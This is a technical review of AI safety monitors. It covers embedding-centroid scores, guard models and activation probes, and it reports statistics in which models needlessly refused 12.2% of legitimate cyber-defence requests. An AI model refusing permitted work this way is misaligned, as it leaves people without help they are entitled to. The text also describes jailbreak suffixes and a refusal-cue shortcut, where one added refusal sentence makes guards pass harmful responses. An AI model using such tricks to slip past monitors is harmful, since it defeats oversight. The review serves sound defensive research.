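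| Dataset | Safe / unsafe test responses | Comparison | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 966 / 902 | Prompts with both kinds of answer | One crowdworker per answer |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1,743 / 1,743 | One safe and one unsafe answer per prompt | People and AI together |
| Aegis 2.0 | 265 / 683 | Not matched by prompt | Jury of three language models |

Kadadekar first merged exact duplicates and discarded those with contradictory labels. Kadadekar then assigned 70% of prompts to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing, keeping all answers to a prompt in the same split. Unlike the sleeper-agent experiment, the audit never tested a centroid on the responses used to compute it.

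Kadadekar used four encoders to turn the responses into vectors. Two were the sentence encoders all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which the sleeper-agent detector also used, and all-mpnet-base-v2. The other two were chat models, the 0.5-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. For these, Kadadekar averaged the final-layer token vectors. Each score was tested 12 times, once for each combination of the three datasets and four encoders.

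Kadadekar also built two deliberately shallow baselines that did not take meaning into account. One used only the logarithm of the response's length, and the training labels determined whether longer responses were scored as safer. The other was a simple classifier (logistic regression) trained on 12 surface features, such as word length, punctuation, capital letters, list formatting and the number of question marks. For comparison, Kadadekar trained the same kind of classifier on the full embeddings with safe and unsafe labels.

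### The centroid against length and style

Each AUC range below runs from the lowest to the highest value across the four encoders. The length and style baselines don't use an encoder, so each has one value per dataset.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe centroid | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Response length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| 12 style features | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
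| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Classifier on embeddings | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

On the two matched datasets, the centroid's AUC ranged from 0.457 to 0.545. After correction for 12 comparisons, seven results differed from chance, six below it and one above. The one above chance was 0.545, for the smaller Qwen model on BeaverTails, where the centroid beat response length by only 0.016. The style features beat the centroid in all 12 tests.

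A simpler test on the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs is to count how often a score rates the safe answer as less risky than the unsafe answer to the same question. With MiniLM, the centroid did so for 48.3% of pairs and the difference of means for 73.1%. With mpnet, the centroid did so for only 40.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

An operator can't know whether to reverse the centroid score without labelled unsafe responses, because the correct sign varies by dataset. With MiniLM, reversal would raise the AUC on Aegis from 0.358 to 0.642 but lower it on BeaverTails from 0.533 to 0.467. An operator with those labels can instead compute the difference of means, which reached an AUC of 0.772 on Aegis with the same encoder.

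The algebra predicted these failures fairly well. Across the 12 tests, the measured gap $\Delta$ had a rank correlation of 0.881 with the AUC, and in ten of them its sign correctly predicted whether the AUC was above or below 0.5. One of the two exceptions is the larger Qwen model on PKU-SafeRLHF, where safe responses scored higher on average by 0.0008 but the AUC was 0.481. Kadadekar treats the correlation as descriptive because the tests share datasets and encoders.

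On Aegis, the cosine between the safe and unsafe means was 0.837 with MiniLM and 0.825 with mpnet, so the unsafe mean must have been at least about a fifth longer than the safe one for $\Delta$ to be negative. The unsafe replies were evidently much more alike than the safe ones. The safe replies in this set come from conversations that people had marked unsafe, and Ghosh and colleagues did not check whether the generated replies were coherent. Evasions, digressions and nonsense could all count as safe, which would explain why the safe replies were less alike, although nobody has tested this.

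Safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt can occupy different regions of embedding space even when centroid scores are weak. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) plots 1,024 responses to each of three prompts, using a chat model's embeddings. For two prompts the safe and unsafe responses form clear clusters, and for the third they overlap but tend towards opposite sides. A monitor with a separate safe reference for every prompt might be able to use this separation. A single centroid averages over thousands of prompts, whose differences in subject probably outweigh the smaller shift from safe to unsafe.

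Like the centroid, the difference of means averages over many prompts, but it performed better in every test. Kadadekar also tried a variant that computes a safe-minus-unsafe direction for each training prompt, scales each to length one and averages them. It reached 0.614 to 0.636 on BeaverTails, a small improvement, and 0.667 to 0.743 on PKU-SafeRLHF, almost no improvement. This suggests that the centroid failed mostly because it lacks an unsafe reference, not because it uses one direction for all subjects.

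The difference of means performs only modestly. On BeaverTails with MiniLM, it beat the 12 style features by 0.027, and part of its signal may come from style. The classifier on full embeddings did better in all 12 tests, so averaging each class discards some of the information in the embeddings.

### What the operator would see

Kadadekar next set thresholds on the validation responses so that at most 5% of the harmful ones would pass, and applied them to the test responses. This fixes the false-negative rate near 5% and lets the false-positive rate fall where it may, which suits an operator whose priority is to miss little. The results with MiniLM were:

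| Dataset | Centroid: harmful passed | Centroid: safe passed | Difference of means: harmful passed | Difference of means: safe passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 5.0% | 8.2% | 4.5% | 8.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.4% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 17.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 4.2% | 1.9% | 5.3% | 24.5% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the centroid passed 6.1% of the safe responses and flagged the rest. Passing 6.4% of all responses at random would have let through as many harmful responses and slightly more safe ones. On Aegis, the centroid was more likely to pass a harmful response than a safe one.

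On PKU-SafeRLHF, the difference of means passed almost three times as many safe responses as the other score and missed fewer harmful ones. But it still flagged 83% of the safe responses, compared with 93.9% for the other score. On BeaverTails the two scores were nearly tied, and the difference of means passed at most 9.5% of safe responses with any encoder.

Raising the allowed miss rate from 5% to 10% helped the difference of means more than it helped the centroid. The best result on matched pairs came from the larger Qwen model on PKU-SafeRLHF. There, the difference of means passed 39.4% of safe responses and 9.9% of harmful ones, compared with 8.4% and 9.7% for the centroid. Even that monitor would flag about six in ten safe responses. Kadadekar recommends the difference of means as a diagnostic baseline, but explicitly not as a filter.

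The false-alarm rates can't be assumed to hold for ordinary chat. Most prompts in these datasets are meant to draw out harmful answers, and the matching keeps only the hard cases, where the model sometimes gave a harmful answer and sometimes didn't. Safe answers to everyday questions might cause fewer false alarms, or they might cause more because they lie far from a centroid built on answers to provocative questions, but the audit didn't test this.

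### What the prompt alone predicts

To find out how much the matching mattered, Kadadekar embedded the prompts without their responses and tried to predict whether each response was safe. Each prompt's score was its similarity to the average embedding of prompts that received safe responses, minus its similarity to the average for prompts that received unsafe ones. If this score predicted the labels well, much of the label could be inferred from the subject of the question alone.

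| Dataset | Prompt only, all responses | Prompt only, audited responses |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.679–0.731 | 0.522–0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.741–0.831 | 0.500 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.642–0.670 | 0.621–0.649 |

With all responses included, a score that used no part of the answer reached an AUC of up to 0.831 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A developer who saw that AUC for a response monitor might well deploy the monitor. Keeping the training and test prompts separate would not reveal the mistake, because test prompts about weapons, for example, resemble training prompts on the same topic.

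The AUC on the matched pairs is exactly 0.5 because each prompt appears once with a safe answer and once with an unsafe one. On BeaverTails it is slightly above 0.5, presumably because a prompt there can have unequal numbers of safe and unsafe answers. Aegis has no such matching, so the difference of means' high AUC on that dataset may partly reflect the subject of the conversation.

One objection to the audit is that the crowdworkers judged the question and answer together, while the encoder processed only the answer. "Yes, that would work" may be harmful after one question and harmless after another. Kadadekar also embedded the prompt and response together, but the centroid's AUC stayed about the same, at 0.515 to 0.546 on BeaverTails and 0.458 to 0.506 on PKU-SafeRLHF. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding the prompt lowered the AUC of a score that used both safe and unsafe centroids, from 0.670 to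 0.615 with MiniLM. An average over all the tokens can't easily represent how an answer relates to its question, and including the same prompt with both answers makes their embeddings more alike.

### Moving a score to another dataset

Operators usually build a monitor from one collection of text and use it on another. Kadadekar simulated this by fitting each score on one dataset and testing it on each of the other two, after removing prompts that appeared in both the fitting and test datasets. The six dataset combinations and four encoders gave 24 tests.

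The centroid's AUC ranged from 0.253 to 0.544 and was below chance whenever Aegis was the test set. The difference of means stayed above chance in all 24 tests, with AUCs of 0.532 to 0.698. It transferred best from BeaverTails to PKU-SafeRLHF, where its AUC with MiniLM was only 0.020 lower than that of a direction fitted on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. But those two datasets have similar prompts, related models and overlapping research teams, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

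The score improved when transferred in the opposite direction. A difference of means fitted on PKU-SafeRLHF reached 0.608 to 0.641 on BeaverTails, compared with 0.588 to 0.622 when fitted on BeaverTails' own training data. This may be because PKU-SafeRLHF supplied twice as many training responses, or because its pairs balance every subject exactly.

Directions fitted on Aegis reached almost 0.8 on that dataset but only 0.532 to 0.579 on others. Some of their success on Aegis probably comes from features specific to it, such as its topics or how its jury labeled responses.

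### Can unlabelled responses restore the direction?

The centroid's main attraction was that it seemed to need no unsafe examples. In principle there is a way to keep most of that advantage, which is to compare the safe mean with the average of a mixed, unlabelled collection. If a share $\pi_u$ of the collection is unsafe, its mean is $\mu_m = (1-\pi_u)\mu_s + \pi_u \mu_u$, and

$$\mu_s - \mu_m = \pi_u (\mu_s - \mu_u).$$

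Subtracting the mixed average from the safe mean therefore gives a shorter vector in the same direction as the difference of means. In the earlier example, a half-unsafe collection has the mean $(0.85, 0)$, and subtracting it from the safe mean gives $(-0.05, 0.1)$, half of $(-0.1, 0.2)$. The vector's length doesn't affect the ranking, so with unlimited data any unsafe share above zero would produce the same one.

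The short length matters with finite data because the safe responses in the mixed collection won't have exactly the same average as those in the labelled set. This discrepancy is the same size however much unsafe material the collection contains, so when the unsafe share is small, the discrepancy dominates the useful part and the resulting direction is largely arbitrary.

Kadadekar tested this on responses to validation prompts, which were not used to compute the safe mean. In the full validation sets, between 29% and 57% of responses were unsafe. A second version reduced this share to 5%. For comparison, a third version used a small set of labelled unsafe responses, the same number as in the 5% version: 105 for BeaverTails, 634 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 80 for Aegis.

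| Reference subtracted from the safe mean | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled, 29–57% unsafe | 0.581–0.609 | 0.623–0.668 | 0.563–0.710 |
| Unlabelled, 5% unsafe | 0.481–0.530 | 0.483–0.533 | 0.460–0.563 |
| 80–634 labelled unsafe responses | 0.571–0.612 | 0.625–0.693 | 0.720–0.791 |
| All labelled training data | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |

Unlabelled data restored much of the direction when at least a third of it was unsafe, but almost none when only 5% was. Ordinary traffic usually contains much less than 5% harmful output, so an operator who averaged last month's logs would recover even less. Using 80 labelled unsafe responses recovered nearly all of the ranking on Aegis, and using 105 did so on BeaverTails. One person could label that many in a day or two.

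The 5% result may be somewhat too pessimistic. The two safe averages in the audit differed by 0.64 to 1.40 times the distance from the safe to the unsafe mean, while the useful part was only 0.05 times that distance. Most of the samples had thousands of responses, so chance probably explains little of that gap. A more likely cause is that the labelled safe set for the two matched datasets came only from the selected prompts, while the unlabelled collection covered all prompts. When Kadadekar drew the reference from the same kind of selected prompts, where the unsafe share was also high, the reference recovered nearly the whole ranking, with 0.583 to 0.613 on BeaverTails and 0.643 to 0.728 on PKU-SafeRLHF. An operator who took both sets from the same stream of traffic could expect a smaller gap than the audit's, but would still have very little unsafe material.

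### How far the results reach

The audit is one author's preprint, and no independent group has repeated it yet. Anonymous reviewers from "FLMSec", probably the NeurIPS workshop *Foundations of Language Model Security*, gave it some outside scrutiny, and Kadadekar thanks them for prompting the length and style baselines. Repeating the audit should be easy because the datasets are public, the code accompanies the preprint, and everything ran on one laptop graphics card.

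All the responses are in English and come from fairly weak models. The encoders aren't recent, and none were trained specifically for safety, so a newer or specialised encoder might separate harmful text from safe text better. The proof would still apply to such an encoder, but its AUCs might differ from those measured here. Kadadekar did not check whether the encoders' input limits truncated safe and unsafe answers differently. Truncation is unlikely to matter much for BeaverTails, where answers average 61 words.

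The labels are a more serious concern, because Kadadekar reused them without a fresh review. In a larger release of BeaverTails, about three people judged each answer, and they agreed on safety 81.68% of the time. *CourtGuard* (2026) interprets this as a sign that many cases are inherently borderline. The smaller release used in the audit had only one judge per answer. PKU-SafeRLHF also has doubtful labels. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to hide a licence plate in order to steal petrol. The answer labelled safe gives advice on hiding the plate, while the one labelled unsafe only asks whether anything would help. Selecting prompts with conflicting labels may concentrate such errors, because one wrong label is enough to make a set of entirely unsafe answers look mixed.

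Random errors pull every AUC towards 0.5, so they could in principle hide a good centroid score. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels in each of two equal classes is wrong at random, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{observed}} - 0.5 = (1 - 2\varepsilon)(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

On BeaverTails, the classifier on embeddings reached an AUC of 0.695 against the same labels. Its true AUC can't exceed 1, so $1 - 2\varepsilon$ must be at least $0.195/0.5 = 0.39$. The centroid's best AUC there was 0.545, and dividing its margin over 0.5 by 0.39 gives $0.045/0.39 \approx 0.115$. Even with the most random label error the data allow, the centroid's true AUC would be only about 0.62. This calculation doesn't cover systematic errors, such as marking every apology safe, which could also distort the results.

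Kadadekar limits the claim to cosine distance from a single average of safe embeddings. The claim doesn't cover methods that also model the spread of the safe responses, or methods that use both safe and unsafe references, as *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) does. The audit also gives little information about refusals, because few responses in any of its three test sets open with one.

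## False alarms on benign refusals

To check whether refusals had affected the audit, Kadadekar removed every response with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I must decline" or "As an AI" in its first 120 characters, then refitted the scores.

| Dataset | Safe responses opening with a refusal | Unsafe responses opening with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 5.1% (about 49) | 0.6% (about 5) |
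| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.2% (about 56) | 0.5% (about 9) |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.8% (about 2) | 2.0% (about 14) |

Removing them moved the AUCs of the centroid and the difference of means by at most 0.015, so refusals don't explain the audit's main results. But this doesn't tell an operator how often either score flags a refusal. If a share $q$ of the safe responses are refusals, the overall AUC is a weighted average:

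$$\text{AUC} = q \cdot \text{AUC}_{\text{refusals}} + (1-q) \cdot \text{AUC}_{\text{other}} .$$

With $q = 0.051$, the overall AUC would be only 0.051 higher if the score ranked every refusal correctly than if it ranked every refusal as riskier than all the harmful responses. A small change in overall AUC can therefore reflect very different treatment of refusals. On BeaverTails, removing refusals lowered the centroid's AUC from 0.533 to 0.523 with MiniLM, which implies an AUC of about 0.72 on the refusals. With the larger Qwen model, the AUC rose from 0.529 to 0.534, which implies about 0.44 on the refusals. Both estimates are rough because Kadadekar refitted the centroid after the removal and there were only about 49 refusals. The audit gives no false-positive rate for refusals at any threshold.

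The phrase search probably missed some refusals too. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a similar search found only 36% of the refusals that people identified among responses to 50 harmful instructions. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) gives an example of how this happens. When asked for statistics showing that blondes are dim-witted, a Qwen model declined without using any stock phrase, replying that no credible evidence supports the claim.

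Refusals are likely to cause more false alarms than other harmless responses because they often repeat the words of the request and because most safe sets contain few refusals.

### Refusals that name the forbidden subject

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates a refusal into a stock statement and a rationale. A stock statement such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" could follow almost any request, but a rationale can name the refused topic.

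In the surprise-party example, "I can't tell you the date of the surprise party" is a benign refusal, and "The date of the surprise party is Saturday" is a leak. Jaccard overlap measures shared wording by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the total number of distinct words across both. The refusal and the leak share 5 of 11 words, an overlap of 0.45. The refusal and the harmless answer "The bakery on the corner closes at five" share only "the", 1 of 15 words, an overlap of 0.07. An encoder that responded mainly to wording would place the refusal much closer to the leak than to the harmless answer.

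The refusal is harmless because of the word "can't", and encoders often give negation little weight. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a deployed check meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing. The check raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two versions fell below 0.60. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in an instruction about patients with chest tightness gave a similarity of 0.9608. The check caught none of 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning, and no edit brought the similarity below 0.832.

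Other encoders show the same weakness. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), the SONAR encoder gave a cosine of 0.96 to two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one with the words "very well" added. Negating one of them raised the cosine to 0.98. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most of the general-purpose encoders tested rated the negation of a headline as at least as close to the original as a paraphrase was. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) tries to fix this by training mpnet, an encoder of the kind used in Kadadekar's audit, on contrasting examples generated by a language model.

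Embeddings do contain some information about negation. People usually negate a sentence by changing a word or two, but they paraphrase by replacing most of the words. In Frias's texts, reversed instructions had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the originals and faithful restatements about 0.06, so an ordinary comparison can't separate the effect of negation from the effect of wording. When Frias matched the overlap, the two best of nine encoder configurations separated reversals from paraphrases with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90, while the deployed configuration stayed near chance. The tests were small, with ten pairs for each combination of wording and meaning, but they suggest that the choice of encoder matters a good deal.

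One-word edits also overstate the problem for response monitors, because a harmful answer of several paragraphs contains steps and details that a refusal lacks, and the encoder can respond to them. A score is most likely to confuse the two when the harmful answer is short and the refusal repeats much of the request. The confusion should also be worse for scores that use unsafe examples, such as the difference of means, because the shared words move the refusal's embedding towards the unsafe average.

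### How the safe set treats refusals

The earlier toy example can show how much the make-up of the safe set matters for refusals. Its safe set had two ordinary answers, at $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the threshold was 0.30. Suppose a second developer builds the centroid from two refusals, at $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and a third uses all four responses. Each monitor then scores two new harmless responses, a helpful answer at $(0.96, 0.28)$ and a refusal at $(0.28, 0.96)$.

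| Safe set | Centroid | Distance of the new answer | Distance of the new refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | $(0.949, 0.316)$ | 0.001 | 0.431 |
| Two refusals | $(0.316, 0.949)$ | 0.431 | 0.001 |
| All four | $(0.707, 0.707)$ | 0.123 | 0.123 |

The first monitor flags the refusal, and the second flags the helpful answer. A developer could end up with the second monitor by taking the "safe" examples from a model's refusals of dangerous requests. It might perform very well in tests on dangerous requests but then flag most of an assistant's useful work.

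Adding a few refusals to the safe set is not enough to fix the first monitor. If refusals make up 5% of the set, about the share in BeaverTails, the new refusal's distance falls only from 0.431 to 0.398, still over the threshold. If refusals make up half the set, both new responses pass, but the centroid lies between the refusals and the other safe responses, so a response that combined refusal wording with an answer could have a distance of zero.

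### Refused and answered attacks on a small model

*The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a Dartmouth study by Xu, directly tested whether distances can separate refusals from harmful answers. It used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open chat model, with 800 harmless prompts and 800 harmful ones. Xu added a suffix to each harmful prompt, chosen by an automated search to make the model more likely to begin its reply with a word like "Sure".

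The model generated only the beginning of each response. Xu then used the guard model Llama Guard to label each beginning as safe or unsafe, and a refusal detector to check for explicit refusals, safety reasons and offers of a safer alternative.

| Label | Prompt | Llama Guard | Refusal detected | Responses | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Harmless | Passed | No | 753 | 226 |
| Refused | Harmful | Passed | Yes | 752 | 226 |
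| Answered | Harmful | Flagged | No | 47 | 14 |
| Other | Either | Any other combination | | 48 | Dropped |

Xu did not use a separate encoder. For each response, Xu averaged the chat model's own hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer, over the first eight tokens of the reply. The distance $d(z, C)$ from a response $z$ to a class $C$ was the average distance to its five nearest training examples in that class, and the risk score was

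$$\text{score}(z) = d(z, \text{refused}) - d(z, \text{answered}) .$$

A high score means that the response is closer to known harmful answers than to known refusals. Xu took the hidden states from layer 9, where the classes were best separated in the training data.

On the 240 test responses to harmful prompts, the score had an AUC of 0.960, an accuracy of 0.883 and an F1 of 0.481. An accuracy of 0.883 means 212 correct decisions and 28 errors. F1 equals $2T/(2T + 28)$, where $T$ is the number of harmful answers caught, so $T$ is 13. The detector therefore missed one harmful answer and flagged 27 of the 226 refusals, a false-positive rate of 12%. The 95% interval, which accounts only for sampling error, is roughly 8% to 17%. This rate is high for a score that had 526 labelled refusals to compare against, more than a safe centroid built from ordinary answers would have.

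Xu also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.587, which looks hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.960. This area is roughly the detector's precision averaged over the thresholds at which it catches each additional harmful answer. A random score would get about 0.058, the share of harmful answers in the test set.

An AUC of 0.960 means that, on average, 4% of refusals outrank a harmful answer. That is about nine of the 226 refusals, which is a lot when there are only 14 harmful answers. Suppose nine refusals ranked above all 14 harmful answers and the other 217 ranked below them. The AUC would be $217/226 = 0.960$, yet the first nine flags would all be false alarms. Precision would be only $14/23$, or 61%, once the detector had caught every harmful answer, and the area under the precision-recall curve would be about 0.42. Xu's figure is higher because some harmful answers ranked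 above nearly all the refusals. With 226 harmful answers and the same nine refusals ranked above them, the AUC would be unchanged, but precision after catching every harmful answer would be 96%.

Most services would have far fewer than 14 harmful answers for every 226 refusals. At one harmful answer per 1,000 refusals, a detector with Xu's error rates would raise about 120 false alarms for each harmful answer it caught.

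The labelling rule also limits what the AUC can show. In the main test, every harmless response is a refusal and every harmful response is not, so a score that only detected refusal wording could do just as well as one that detected harm. Xu included two control comparisons that help with this. They use a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between two class averages divided by the spread within the classes:

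| Classes compared | Ratio at layer 9 |
|---|---|
| Refused and benign | 0.568 |
| Refused and answered | 0.275 |
| Answered and benign | 0.253 |

Refusals differed from ordinary answers about twice as clearly as harmful answers did. Xu attributes this to differences in wording and response structure. A monitor that flagged departures from ordinary answers would therefore tend to flag refusals before harmful answers.

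Part of the gap arises because the refusals were similar to each other, and a small spread raises the ratio. Refusals in the test set had a mean distance of 1.326 to their own class, compared with 2.897 for benign answers. Harmful answers were so scattered that they were slightly closer to the refusals (2.911) than to other harmful answers (2.976), although their class had only 33 training examples. Xu did not test a centroid of ordinary answers. A text encoder might also give a different pattern from a chat model's hidden states.

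### Needless refusals

Xu's "other" category included refusals of harmless prompts, so the 12% false-positive rate applies only to refusals of harmful requests. Refusing a harmless request is unhelpful, but a monitor of harmful output should not flag either kind of refusal. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) labels a response harmful only if it gives usable help with a harmful request. It treats refusals and text that merely repeats the request as safe, and measures needless refusals separately.

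A monitor that embeds only the response gives a stock refusal such as "Sorry, I can't discuss that" the same score whether the user asked for a bakery's opening hours or for something dangerous. Whether the request was harmless matters more when the refusal names its subject, or when needless refusals are common enough to account for many of the false alarms.

False alarms on benign refusals can be very common. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, in which all the requests were legitimate, and found that models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them. A monitor that flagged every refusal in these conversations and no other harmless response would have a false-positive rate of about 12%. Many of those refusals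 would also be about subjects with alarming vocabulary, which the refusals might repeat.

Safety training can create this association between a word and a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* describes training a model on 256 harmful queries that each contained one of five words, including "kill" and "steal". When only the responses to queries with one particular word used a stock refusal statement, the model became less willing to answer harmless queries containing that word. Its willingness to answer harmless queries containing the other four words hardly changed.

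A monitor's error rate on justified refusals may not predict its error rate on needless ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the directions for the two inside a language model only partly overlapped, with a cosine of 0.41 at one layer. Within a single task, needless refusals lay fairly close to harmless requests that the model had answered, but the distance was much larger when the comparison pooled different tasks. If text encoders behave similarly, using a separate safe set for each task might produce fewer false alarms on needless refusals than using one general set. Nobody seems to have tried this with a response monitor.

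Monitors that use the model's internal activations can also flag harmless prompts that the model needlessly refuses. Mishra and colleagues gave several models a harmless request for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Gemma-3-12B refused, and a monitor that used its activations just before the reply flagged the prompt. Llama-3-8B answered, and the same kind of monitor did not flag the prompt. At that position, the monitor was mostly detecting whether the model was about to refuse.

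### Flags on requests the model refuses

Mishra and colleagues also report that guard models and internal monitors flag refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. The figure is accurate, but it comes from an experiment on prompts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested the monitors on 647 harmful requests, each assessed before any response existed. Flags on refused requests were therefore correct, so the figure is not a false-alarm rate on refusals, though it could easily be mistaken for one.

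Karne wrote each request in blunt, direct and indirect versions with the same intent. Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones in at least one of eight attempts. Each monitor had a threshold at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. For the indirect versions, the results were:

| Monitor | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged | Ratio |
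|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

The first four are guard models that process only the prompt's text, and the other three use the chat model's activations. Latent Guard is the closest to an embedding score, since it scores a prompt by its similarity to the average harmful prompt minus its similarity to the average harmless one.

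Karne argues that the chat model and the monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne computed the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on blunt and indirect requests, then added it while the guard processed indirect requests. The share of answered requests that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%, with the text unchanged. Adding a direction computed from harmless requests raised it to 96%. Karne calls the results consistent with the explanation but not proof, because they come from one intervention on one guard.

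Karne tested no responses, so the experiment supports only a cautious inference about response monitors. Models refuse blunt requests most often, and a refusal that repeats a blunt request may keep some of its wording. A response monitor sensitive to bluntness could then wrongly flag the refusal.

Karne's attempts to retrain the guard are more directly useful to a developer who wants to reduce false alarms by adding refusals to the safe examples. After training on harmful requests in their original wording and ordinary harmless prompts, Qwen3Guard caught 42% of the answered indirect requests. Adding 1,350 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones lowered this to 4%, because the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe. Training on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of bluntness raised it to 89%, with false alarms on 1.1% of indirect harmless prompts. Similarly, if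 refusal wording appears only in the safe examples, a classifier may learn that an apology makes a response safe, so the training data should also include harmful responses that apologise.

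## Harmful responses that contain refusal language

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, the training data for the guard model WildGuard, all labelled harmless. When the researchers added refusal sentences to harmful responses, guard models often changed their classification to harmless, although the harmful content was still there. They call this the refusal-cue shortcut. No one appears to have run the same test on a distance score, but the result shows how a score could come to make the same error.

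### An association in the training data

Feng and colleagues audited WildGuardMix and GR-Train, the training data for GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The counts cover only responses to harmful prompts:

| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Complies, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
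| Refuses, harmful | 0 | 114 |

The imbalance exists because developers often build such datasets by collecting harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without that training.

A rule that passed every refusal and flagged everything else would correctly label 18,992 of the 21,286 WildGuardMix responses (89%), including every harmful one. On GR-Train it would be right 93% of the time. A guard can therefore label this training data very accurately while learning little about harm.

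The usual definitions of harm don't support the rule. Annotators for WildGuardTest, the test set from *WildGuard* (2024), had to mark a response harmful if it contained any of the listed kinds of harmful content, and a refusal elsewhere in the response doesn't remove that content. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) explicitly tells its judge model that a disclaimer does not make a response safe.

Models also produce mixed responses without anyone adding a sentence. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports that a standard refusal judge wrongly counted partial refusals, and refusals followed by general information about the harmful topic, as full refusals. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to separate these cases from full refusals.

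### Same harmful content, one added sentence

Feng and colleagues took the 282 responses in WildGuardTest that people had labelled harmful and added one sentence at the start, middle or end of each. They left the prompt and the rest of the response unchanged. Three of the added sentences were common refusals from WildGuardMix. Three others were controls that contained no refusal, such as an irrelevant fact. The controls matter because any extra sentence can change a verdict close to the threshold.

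The detection failure rate is

$$\text{DFR} = \frac{\text{harmful responses flagged originally but passed after an addition}}{\text{all harmful responses}} .$$

A response counts once if at least one of the three sentences changes the guard's verdict on it. The denominator includes harmful responses that the guard had already missed, so the rate can't exceed the guard's original recall.

WildGuard, for example, flagged 190 of the 282 unaltered responses, a recall of 67.4%. Its failure rate was 37.72% with refusals at the start, or about 106 responses, more than half of those it had caught. The rate with the controls was 0.71%, or two responses. A single refusal sentence was enough to produce the 37.72% failure rate. If adding that sentence didn't lead WildGuard to flag any responses it had originally missed, recall would fall to about 30%.

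A fragment of a refusal sentence that did not itself express refusal changed none of WildGuard's verdicts. This suggests that WildGuard was responding to the expression of refusal, not merely to words that often occur near such an expression.

### Results for nine guards

The table gives results for sentences added at the start of the response. Recall is for the unaltered responses.

| Guard | Training data | Recall | Failure rate, refusals | Failure rate, controls |
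|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Undisclosed | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% |
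| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data had failure rates close to their control rates. That dataset includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which offer other help, explain the danger or change the subject instead of just refusing. A guard trained on them can learn to recognise safe responses by more than their refusal wording.

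This pattern fits the training-data explanation but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in their base models and training methods. A stronger test, which Feng and colleagues didn't run, would be to train the same model on two versions of one dataset, one with harmful responses that contain refusals and one without.

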